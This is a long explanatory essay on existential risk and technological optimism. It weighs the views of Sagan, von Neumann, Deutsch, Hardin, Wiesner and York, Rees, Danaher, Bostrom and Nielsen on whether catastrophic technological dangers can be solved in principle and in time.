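# Must humanity's catastrophic technological problems be solvable, and does history suggest they will be solved?

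## What does it mean to say that human survival is not guaranteed?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Asteroids and volcanoes have always threatened to cause one. Since 1945 humans have also had weapons and industries that might, and scientists and philosophers have argued about whether humanity can expect to survive its own inventions. Two of the best-known early participants were John von Neumann (1903–1957), a mathematician who helped to found game theory and whose computer was used to help develop the hydrogen bomb, and Carl Sagan (1934–1996), an astronomer at Cornell University who presented the television series *Cosmos*. Both held that nothing in nature rules out such a catastrophe, though neither thought one was certain.

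Under this definition, a war that killed several hundred million people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. In a 1983 essay on nuclear war, Sagan explained that the difference between such a war and extinction matters because extinction also prevents every later birth. He put the loss at some 500 trillion people, assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about a century and ten million more years for the species. Philosophers still dispute the details of the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys some definitions based on what an event turns out to have destroyed and others based on the prospects it takes away at the time. A world dictatorship that looks permanent but falls after some centuries could count as an existential catastrophe under the second kind of definition but not the first.

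### Sagan's time of perils

Sagan wrote in chapter 8 of *Billions and Billions* (1997) that most species that ever lived are extinct, and that the dinosaurs died out after flourishing for 180 million years. He concluded that "No species is guaranteed its tenure on this planet" (reproduced by the writer Matthew Kressel). He added that humans are the first species to devise the means of their own destruction.

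Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, imagined the same history on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent creatures discover through experiment that nature follows laws. This knowledge quickly gives them the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit how anyone may use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. Rethink Priorities, in *Charting the precipice*, credits Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit with the general idea, which later writers on catastrophic risk took up. The idea remains a conjecture, because nobody has observed a second technological civilisation and so nobody knows what share of them survive.

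The evidence Sagan did have came from the history of technology on Earth. Chemists invented chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists didn't find out that these gases attack the ozone layer until 1974. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but researchers, including Sagan, didn't describe nuclear winter, the worldwide cold that smoke from burning cities could cause, until 1983. Each time, it took roughly four decades or more to understand what the invention could do. Sagan inferred that technologies now in use or under development probably carry dangers that nobody has noticed yet. The dates support that inference, but they give little idea of how many of those dangers would be existential.

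The survival of earlier generations is weak evidence that humanity will survive dangers those generations never faced. In the same chapter of *Billions and Billions*, Sagan considered the objection that every generation has thought its troubles unique and possibly fatal, yet each has lived to raise the next. He allowed that this objection once had some merit and still served as a counterweight to hysteria. But people with hand axes and fire, spread at a hundredth of a person per square kilometre, could not have wrecked the global environment even if they had tried. Their descendants live at about ten per square kilometre and have far stronger tools, which they only partly understand. Sagan's answer does not show that any particular warning is true, and he conceded that scholars still disagreed about how near the various catastrophes were. It also leaves open how much a run of failed predictions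 should count against the next one.

### No law against terrible outcomes

Sagan also found no compelling evidence for a "cosmic Parent" who would save humans from themselves. He said so in an earlier version of the passage on species, written for a 1991 anthology and reproduced in The Marginalian's *Carl Sagan on the Meaning of Life* (2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) that many people who would agree with Sagan still reason as if the parent existed. They trust technology or democracy, feel that such things cannot lead to anything irreparable, and only afterwards look for arguments to support that feeling.

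Yudkowsky's thought experiment uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three live neighbours will be alive, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell will be dead. Mathematicians have proved that the game can carry out any computation, and Yudkowsky supposes that a large enough grid could contain thinking beings. What follows from a given starting pattern is a mathematical fact. A benevolent god might stop a machine that was running the pattern, but could no more change that fact than change the sum of two and two. Each step depends only on the previous step and the rule, which counts live neighbours and takes no account of suffering or fairness, so nothing in the rule prevents a pattern from leading to the death of every being in the grid.

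Yudkowsky holds that nothing in the real universe guarantees human survival. The laws of physics still apply when the outcome would be catastrophic, and nobody has made sure that people can solve the problems they face. A twelfth-century peasant could not escape death, however wisely he acted, and a whole planet can be in the same position.

A believer in a God who intervenes will reject the comparison, and someone who thinks consciousness needs a soul will deny that the grid could hold anyone who suffers. The second objection does little to weaken the argument, because the conclusion needs only a universe in which events follow from laws and earlier conditions. A more important limit is that physics does rule out many disasters, just as it rules out many harmless events. No bomb, for example, can release more energy than its material contains. Whether a given catastrophe is possible is therefore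 a question for detailed science. Yudkowsky's argument removes one bad reason for confidence, the feeling that something so dreadful could not be allowed to happen. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and he offered it as something to absorb before arguing about probabilities.

### Hope without a cure-all

In his 1978 magazine article *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan considered why astronomers had found no trace of other civilisations. Some colleagues were tempted to infer that civilisations are few or that all of them destroy themselves. Sagan called such despair "quite premature", since the silence had many other possible explanations. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the passage and credits Sagan with the speculation that technical civilisations may inevitably kill themselves, but Sagan was reporting that inference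 in order to resist it. He did write that self-destruction would be the most likely explanation if a long and thorough search found nothing. A single message, he added, would prove that some civilisation had lived through its "technological adolescence".

His wording about solutions changed over the years. In the 1991 text he wrote that nuclear war, environmental catastrophe and the other great threats "can only be solved by humans", which makes humans responsible for solving them but allows that they may fail. By 1997 he was claiming that humans have the ability to solve nearly all our problems, which "are made by humans and can be solved by humans". He gave no proof, and "nearly" leaves room for exceptions.

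Sagan was more guarded in *Pale Blue Dot*. He thought that dangerous technologies might already have spread too widely, that leaders might think only of the short term, and that people might be too foolish to see which dangers were real. But he also pointed out that humans had made lasting social changes that almost everyone had thought impossible. "No one can say how it will turn out", he wrote. He did not think that giving up technology would help. A simple farming society would need a powerful elite to suppress new knowledge, and rivalry would eventually undo that suppression. The Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of hunter-gatherers, and they would be helpless against an asteroid. The same science produced both threats and remedies, and Sagan judged that neither was ahead. He wanted self-sufficient settlements on other worlds so that no disaster on one planet could reach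 everyone.

Von Neumann had come to a similar position four decades earlier. *Fortune* magazine had asked well-known figures to describe America in 1980 under the title "The Fabulous Future", and The Free Press singles out his contribution as the one that did not share the general optimism. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that because human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities, faster machines had mainly enlarged the area over which states, armies and firms operated, rather than saving time. In his account, this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created as long as there was more room, but by 1955 operations covered the whole Earth and there was no room left. He saw nuclear weapons as the extreme case of a general trend, and wrote that "nobody can say" how the crisis would end.

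Von Neumann did not believe in banning technologies. As the annotated reprint in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) shows, he thought the branches of science were so entangled that stopping one for good would mean stopping them all. Useful and harmful techniques were so closely related that even military secrecy kept them apart for only about five years. Anyone who broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so it would have to hold worldwide, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already resolved their conflicts. He would have preferred an end to war, but he remembered that the revulsion against war after 1918 had faded within twenty years. The remaining option he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes the blogger Scott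 Alexander, who took this as the smartest man in the world "admitting he's not sure what to do".

Yet von Neumann ended with some hope. He wrote, in lines reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, that the human species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". This fits poorly with the rest of his essay. If earlier societies came through because they had room to expand, and that room is gone, their success is a poor guide to what happens next. He called it only "the most hopeful answer", and he warned that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong. Some of his own were wrong too, such as his expectation that within a few decades energy might be free and the climate under human control.

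### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Sagan's remark that humans can solve their problems and von Neumann's remark that humans come through are both hopeful, but they concern different things. At least four claims are in play:

- A solution exists. Some course of action that the laws of nature permit would remove or contain the danger, which makes it *solvable in principle*.
- People can find the solution with the knowledge and means within their reach.
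- People will find it and put it into practice before the catastrophe happens, so that the danger is *solved in time*.
- Humanity survives.

A problem can have a solution that nobody is able to find, people can know a solution and fail to use it, and they can solve one problem and still die from another. A large asteroid on course for Earth would miss if it were pushed decades before impact. That was as true in 1100 as it is now, but nobody in 1100 could have worked out how to push it. If the asteroid comes in 2100 instead, engineers may know exactly what to do while governments argue over who should pay until it is too late. Even if governments act and the asteroid misses, a plague could kill everyone ten years later. People could also survive without solving anything, since the asteroid might pass by on its own.

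The physicist David Deutsch holds that enough knowledge will overcome any problem that the laws of nature allow anyone to overcome. This optimism, like Sagan's sentence of 1997, is about whether solutions exist and whether people can find them. We can't infer from either whether people will gain the knowledge before the danger arrives. Von Neumann's "congenital ability" is a claim about survival, but he drew it from the historical record without saying how much of that record was due to skill.

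### When does a danger count as solved?

The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the rate is *h* and stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. At an illustrative rate of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 per cent, a thousand years about 37 per cent, and ten thousand years about 1 in 22,000. Any constant rate above zero, however low, eventually leads to catastrophe.

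If the rate falls over time, humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the yearly risk starts at one in a thousand and halves every century. It never reaches zero, but the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent. This is why it matters so much whether Sagan's time of perils is temporary. Carl Shulman, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Time of perils*, thinks it quite likely that the rate will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation lasts that long, partly because wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters. Even if this forecast is right, civilisation could end before the risk falls.

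People call a danger "solved" in three different situations. In the first, they have removed it. Once engineers have shifted an asteroid onto a safe orbit, it adds nothing to the hazard rate, and nobody has to do further work to keep it that way.

They may have the danger *under continuing control*. In a commentary recorded for the tenth anniversary of *Cosmos*, which *Our Technological Adolescence* transcribes, Sagan welcomed the first cuts in nuclear arsenals but pointed out that some 50,000 weapons remained, a tiny fraction of which could bring on nuclear winter. Treaties and safeguards can lower the yearly probability of nuclear war, but only while governments maintain them. Von Neumann's long sequence of correct decisions is control of this kind, and its risk also builds up over time. If each year's decisions have a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of avoiding it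 for a thousand years in a row is about 37 per cent.

Or the danger may *not have struck yet*. Nobody has deflected the asteroid or even seen it, and the hazard rate has not changed. The number of years without a catastrophe cannot alone distinguish this case from the other two, although the prospects for the next century may be far worse in this one.

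## Does every catastrophic problem have a solution in principle?

The best-known argument that every problem has a solution comes from David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he holds that people will always face problems but that none of them is insurmountable. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his principle of optimism, "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." If he is right, people may not yet know how to handle a dangerous technology, but they could handle it with the right knowledge.

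### From the laws of physics to soluble problems

In a passage that the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces, Deutsch sorts all conceivable changes to physical objects into three kinds. Some, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because the laws of nature forbid them. Others, such as the formation of stars from hydrogen, happen spontaneously. The rest happen only where the right knowledge is present, in brains or in genes. Raw materials become a radio telescope only if somebody knows how to build one, and air and water become a tree only through the information in its genes. Deutsch concludes that making any particular change, with a given amount of time and resources, is either impossible under the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge.

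He defends this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the laws of nature allowed some change, yet no technology could ever bring it about, whatever anyone knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch assumes that every regularity has an explanation, and this one's would have to be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws would then forbid the change, which contradicts the starting point. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, later proposed rebuilding fundamental physics on the same division between possible and impossible transformations. The argument about problems needs only the division, so it could hold even if that larger programme failed.

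Deutsch applies this division to evils in a chapter excerpted as *The Bright Side*. He points out that a sick person is a physical object, and that no law of physics rules out turning this object into the same person in good health. He concludes that every disease has a cure, known or not, except for brain damage that has destroyed the information making up the patient's personality. He argues that if the laws of physics allow people to remove an evil, it persists only because they don't know how.

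This reasoning needs three further premises. First, removing an evil must be a physical change, or the division would not cover it. Second, the limits that physics imposes must not be evils, or some evils would be permanent. Deutsch states this assumption, and he gives prophecy and solving insoluble mathematical problems as examples of impossible things that progress does not require. Third, people must be able to create whatever knowledge a solution requires, so there can be no fixed limit to what humans can explain.

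Deutsch does not promise that solutions will come in time. He calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and says that people fail because they did not know enough soon enough. His division already includes a time limit. If a comet is due in six months and the only rockets that could deflect it would take a year to build, the laws of physics may make it impossible to save the planet with what is available. Deutsch would call that a parochial evil, one that particular people cannot overcome at a particular moment. This offers some comfort with most evils, because doctors can eventually cure a disease that killed their grandparents. But extinction leaves no later generation to do better, and like the brain damage in his exception, it destroys the knowledge needed to reverse it.

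### Are the premises true?

The second law of thermodynamics appears to be a counterexample. The energy available for useful work is running down, and on the standard account the universe will end up cold and lifeless, which looks like an evil that physics imposes. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher discusses possible escapes. One, suggested by the philosopher Dan Weijers, is that advanced technology might let life move into new parts of the universe as the old ones became uninhabitable, though Danaher calls this very speculative. The end of the universe has little bearing on the next thousand years, but it shows that Deutsch has assumed something about physics that nobody has established.

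A more immediate problem is that nobody can foresee everything a new invention will do, as chlorofluorocarbons showed. Deutsch can fairly reply that people still learned about the danger later, but they could do so because the damage was gradual. If an invention's first serious accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

Critics have also attacked the premise about human understanding. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the journalist John Horgan quotes Deutsch's belief that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" and reports that Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, challenged it. Rees argues that some things may be beyond human understanding, just as quantum mechanics is beyond chimpanzees. Horgan sides with Rees in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, arguing that natural selection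 shaped human brains for reproduction and that most physicists don't really grasp quantum mechanics either. But engineers have used that theory to build lasers and transistors, so people can solve problems without fully understanding the science involved. The comparison with chimpanzees makes a limit on human understanding plausible, but it doesn't show that this limit would prevent people from finding the solution to any particular danger.

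Knowledge can also be unobtainable for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Suppose a weapon will go off unless someone enters a random code of 256 binary digits. Anyone who knew the code could easily disarm the weapon, but there are about 10^77 possible codes. A computer that tried a billion billion codes every second for ten billion years would cover less than one part in 10^41 of them. Deutsch could answer that an engineer might cut the power or find a flaw in the lock, and with real devices this is often true. But if the designer has ruled out those options, a solution exists that nobody can find.

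### Does refusing to build it count?

If refusing to build a technology counts as a solution, the danger from any unbuilt technology is solvable in principle, because no law of physics compels anyone to build it. By that standard, every catastrophe that humans might inflict on themselves has a solution, so the claim that one exists is almost uninformative.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) noticed how easily people can "solve" a problem by changing it. He asks how to win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who understands the game perfectly, which is impossible within the rules. A player could hit the opponent over the head or falsify the records. Hardin says most adults refuse to play, which is sensible but doesn't win the game.

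Whether a danger can be solved depends on where people are starting from and what they want to keep. If terrorists already have the instructions for a weapon, it is too late to prevent its invention. If nobody has it yet, preventing it requires every rival to hold back, and von Neumann doubted that nations could enforce such a ban before they had settled their conflicts. Giving up technology may also remove a protection, since Sagan's hunter-gatherers would have no defense against an asteroid. The useful question is therefore whether people can contain the danger from their present situation while keeping what they need, and the answer could be no.

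### Goals that conflict

People can sometimes achieve either of two goals but not both. A government can keep a secret stock of weapons, or it can prove to foreign inspectors that it has none, but it cannot do both at once. No discovery will help, because the two goals logically contradict each other.

Hardin makes a similar point about population, saying that it is mathematically impossible to maximise two variables at the same time. This isn't always true, since one option is sometimes best on both counts, but it holds where the goals compete. Hardin estimates that a person needs about 1,600 kilocalories a day to stay alive, and more for everything else, from work to music. Suppose a valley produces 16 million kilocalories of food a day. It can keep 10,000 people barely alive, or it can give 5,000 people twice that minimum. A better crop would raise both figures, but any given harvest would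 still require the same choice.

Deutsch can treat each pair of goals as a single change and apply his division to the pair. If the laws of nature or logic rule out having both, people have to give something up, and the question is whether that loss is an evil. He thinks human values and objectives can keep improving indefinitely, so people may learn to stop wanting the impossible combination. A government that came to feel safe without secret weapons would lose very little by giving them up. But if survival required something most people would hate, such as permanent surveillance of everyone, the impossibility of having both safety and freedom would itself be an evil, and Deutsch's premise about physical prohibitions would be false. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that survival would require such surveillance.

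### Can knowledge settle a conflict of interests?

A military rival, unlike a disease, has a reason to defeat the measures used against it. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, and Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered this problem in nuclear war and asked whether new weapons or defences could make either superpower safer.

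Wiesner and York's case against missile defence rested partly on arithmetic. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down about a tenth of the attacking aircraft was enough for victory, because at that rate a bomber and its crew could deliver only ten loads of explosive on average. By 1964 an attacker could easily have ten times as many missiles as there were important industrial targets, and one thermonuclear warhead would be enough to destroy each target. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of the missiles would therefore fail. Defenders also had to start late, because they could not design a system until they knew something about the weapons it had to stop. When the United States developed Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming warheads, missile designers came up with decoys and multiple warheads that overwhelmed it, and the programme ended. Wiesner and York thought that work on defences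 was the best way to promote the invention of devices to defeat them.

Meanwhile both countries had become less secure as their military power grew. Wiesner and York estimated that a Soviet attack in the early 1950s would have caused millions of American casualties, and that by 1964 the number could be around 100 million. Their professional judgement, which they did not claim to have proved, was that "this dilemma has no technical solution". They were optimistic about a political solution. They hoped that the partial test ban of 1963 would lead to a complete one, and that the inspections this required would build enough confidence for disarmament.

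Their example raises a difficulty for Deutsch. The laws of physics also allow people with the right knowledge to destroy a city. If a missile that can get through any defence is physically possible, then a defence that can stop any missile is impossible, however much the defenders learn. More knowledge makes both threats and remedies achievable, and Deutsch's division does not show which will prevail.

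Hardin took up their judgement four years later. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and demands little or no change in human values or morality. His example of a problem without one is a pasture open to everybody. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly the whole gain, which Hardin writes as +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own share is only a fraction of −1. With those figures the group would roughly break even, so the pasture ends in tragedy only if the total damage exceeds the gain.

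Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, shared equally by all ten. A herder who adds an animal gains 1, loses 0.2 and comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten do it, each gains 1, loses 2 and ends up 1 behind. A herder who held back while the other nine went ahead would end up 1.8 behind. Each herder therefore does better by adding an animal whatever the others do, so they can ruin the pasture even if they all know that everyone would be better off if nobody added one.

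Now suppose they agree to charge 1.5 units for every extra animal. Adding one would then leave its owner 0.7 units worse off, so nobody does, and nobody pays. The charge works without any improvement in the grass or the cattle. Hardin calls this kind of remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his examples include taxes and parking fines. Another remedy is private property. In a later encyclopedia article, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he describes a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa that showed up in satellite photographs from 1974. The patch was a fenced ranch with plenty of grass, where the owners moved their animals to a new fifth of the land each year. Outside the fence, where nomads' herds grazed freely, the ground cover was devastated. The ranch shows that an institution can preserve a pasture, though it did so for the people who owned it.

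Deutsch would probably reply that the herders lacked knowledge, because they did not know how to set up a rule everyone would keep. Designing a treaty or a court takes knowledge, just as designing a rocket does. In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says an end to war is possible because war is an evil and all evils come from a lack of knowledge. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only engineers produce solutions. People had to invent taxes, property law and arms inspections, and Wiesner, York and Hardin all recommended remedies of this kind.

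But the reply uses the word "knowledge" very broadly. In *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an imagined reader asks whether Deutsch's principle covers even Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A dictator may understand what he is doing and want the result, in which case the missing knowledge must be other people's knowledge of how to stop him. If every failure to stop a dictator or to cooperate counts as a lack of knowledge, it is hard to imagine any case that would count against the principle.

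Knowing a good rule does not put it into force, either. Someone has to collect the charge from the herders and deal with cheats, which takes one person's effort for the benefit of all ten. Each herder may prefer to leave that work to someone else, which is the original problem again. Ten neighbours can often settle this themselves or go to court. No court can compel nuclear-armed states, so they need an arrangement that each will keep voluntarily. The laws of physics allow such an arrangement, just as they allow the herders to leave their extra animals at home, but whether the states have enough reason to accept it depends on their interests and how far they trust each other.

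### Deutsch and Rees in 2015

Deutsch and Rees took part in a public discussion in October 2015. The RSA, a London society, had joined with the British Museum and King's College London to ask whether people still needed the Enlightenment's optimism about knowledge, now that some leading scientists and entrepreneurs were warning about threats to human existence. According to the summary in organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch argued that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge, while Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks.

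A book review published by AIP, the American Institute of Physics, quotes Rees's view that there seems to be no scientific impediment to a sustainable world after 2050. He is pessimistic because of "intractable politics and sociology". In Philps (2019), *Astrophysicist Martin Rees*, he speaks of the gap between the wonderful uses people could make of new technologies and what is actually happening. So he accepts much of what Deutsch says about the existence of solutions, but he worries that people will not use them.

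Deutsch would call this political failure another kind of ignorance. If ignorance is the whole trouble, the natural response is to learn faster. But Rees still disagrees, because he also sees a danger in what people learn. In Mason's podcast interview *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, Rees says that even a few people now have the power to cause massive disruption through cyber and biological attacks. Faster learning could give such people new weapons before anyone else had worked out how to stop them. Deutsch's principle does not exclude this, because it concerns what people could achieve, not the order in which they will achieve it.

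### Weak and strong techno-optimism

Danaher distinguishes several forms of optimism about technology. His example of an optimist is Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, who told a journalist in 2019 that you "can invent your way out of any box" and that he was sure people would do so with climate change. Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. The strongest techno-optimists believe that good will certainly prevail by a long way, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest believe that good might prevail by a small margin, with technology important but not decisive. Moderate optimists think good is more likely than not to prevail.

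Deutsch does not fit neatly on this scale. He is certain that solutions are possible but refuses to prophesy that people will succeed, and he counts much more than machines as "knowledge". Danaher also asks a different question, whether good prevails over bad, and it could do so for several centuries before a catastrophe ended everything.

Danaher rejects the strong form as a view about the future. Nobody can predict technological development far ahead, and people can use many inventions for good or ill. He thinks a society needs institutions to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into material technology. Markets now favour profitable ideas and democracies favour ideas the majority likes, but neither specifically selects for what will benefit humanity in the long run.

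He defends a modest optimism based on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology could help good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. In his view, people who believe they can succeed are more likely to act in ways that bring success, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it. To support this point about belief, he cites psychological studies in which people tended to do better if they thought well of their romantic partners, as did patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence events.

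That evidence does not establish the conclusion. A hopeful patient may feel less stress and take better care of herself, but governments and companies do not respond to hope in the same way. A company that is confident it can fix any accident may take fewer precautions. Danaher partly addresses this by following the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti in warning people not to assume that everything will be fine and sit back. His argument works best against people who do nothing because they think their efforts are useless.

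### What remains of the case for optimism

Deutsch's argument sets a high standard for anyone who calls a problem hopeless. They have to show that the laws of physics or logic rule out every remaining response, including political ones, not just that every attempt so far has failed. Wiesner and York were careful to rule out only technical solutions. Hardin was less careful about population growth. He argued that the freedom to choose the size of one's family had to end, and he noted that no prosperous population had held its growth at zero for any length of time. The populations of Japan and Italy have since begun to shrink, although neither country limits how many children a couple may have. Horgan still thinks that science has limits, but he writes in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch* that Deutsch persuaded him that humans can solve many of their self-inflicted problems, especially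 war, if they do not accept them as inevitable.

Deutsch also warns against assuming that a hard problem is unlikely to be solved. Mathematicians often solve hard problems and leave easy ones alone because they find them dull. When Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing, he said that the rocket would need alloys that nobody had yet invented. People could rationally support the project without knowing its chance of success, but if it had failed, the country would have lost money and some lives. Someone deciding whether to develop a technology that might kill everyone needs to know the odds much more, and Deutsch does not give them. His guess about history is not reassuring either, since he thinks that optimism took hold in a few earlier societies and soon ended in all of them.

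Deutsch illustrates his attitude with the story of a prisoner who avoids immediate execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. In that time the king might die, the prisoner might escape, or he might think of a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Deutsch says that the list of possibilities is infinite and that only one of them has to come true. This is a good reason for the prisoner to keep thinking, but his chance of surviving depends on how likely each possibility is. If he has twenty independent ways out, each with a 3 per cent chance of working, he has about a 46 per cent chance of surviving. If the best way out has a 1 per cent chance and each further one has half the chance of the one before, he has at most a 2 per cent chance, even if the list is infinite.

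## Could there be technologies that civilisation cannot survive discovering?

Some knowledge might destroy the people who acquire it, which would challenge Deutsch's view that knowledge is the remedy for every evil. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody seems to have drawn one yet, but people cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks humanity's strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black balls.

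### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world with three features, all of which the present world has:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
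- No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, which as a share of humanity is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Humanity could still recover from such a loss, so a technology could meet this definition without causing an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires an existential catastrophe. He uses the lower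 threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and a disaster well short of extinction might justify them.

He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because people might change the conditions that make the technology so dangerous.

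### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. A bomb that uses this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to get the same explosion from cheap materials available in any town.

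He then describes attempts to contain the discovery. Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists wonder why, and some work it out. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. A ban on the materials fails at first because they are already everywhere. In the optimistic version, after several cities are destroyed, governments resort to informers, police raids and executions on the spot, and people abandon the cities. In the pessimistic version, civil wars fought with the new bombs reduce society until nobody can build another, and the danger returns as soon as industry recovers.

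The argument depends on how many people would use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. One in a million of eight billion people is 8,000. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still succeed. With an engineered disease, a single success might kill billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the police would need about a 99.9987 per cent chance of stopping each one. A technology can therefore create what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability by being either extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive.

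The thought experiment shows how much the world depended after 1945 on the difficulty of making the material for nuclear weapons, a physical fact that nobody had chosen. That difficulty is part of the reason secrecy, treaties and police work could limit the weapons' spread. But the thought experiment is not evidence that any equally destructive weapon is easy to make, and physicists know that nuclear weapons are not. The figure of one in a million is also a guess. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an online critique, points out that the danger comes only from people who have both the motive and the means. People who want a global catastrophe for its own sake may be few and not very competent, and attacks that look feasible have still not happened, although the means have not existed for long.

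Bostrom also asserts that humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously hard to prove in science.

### Disasters that nobody wants

A technology could also devastate civilisation through people with ordinary motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors are able to cause the devastation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", changes some facts about the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could keep enough missiles safe, especially in submarines, to retaliate after any attack, so neither could disarm the other by striking first. Suppose instead that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect. The side that fired first would have destroyed the other and come through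 fairly well. Two governments that both preferred peace might then have gone to war because each feared that the other was about to attack.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage, like the herders on Hardin's shared pasture. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause the disaster. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half of humanity to join a destructive practice. If people became altruistic enough to refuse any gain below 2 per cent, they would avert the disaster only where the gain lay between those two figures.

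His last category, Type-0, covers accidents that even cautious and cooperative people would cause because they wrongly believed a technology's benefits exceeded its risks. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility put its chance at practically zero. Bostrom accepts their result but notes that the analysis could contain a hidden flaw.

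### A world that only looks friendly

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. The two hypotheses don't cover every case, since a technology might leave civilisation with an even chance of surviving. Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still consider it too obvious to need an argument. He asks them whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning ways of causing immense destruction that are simple, cheap and very hard for governments to control.

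Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand to show that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. A thin coat of oxide keeps each grain stable, and carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. If somebody set the sand alight, the fire could feed itself and spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then any of them could start the fire. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry and no detailed calculations.

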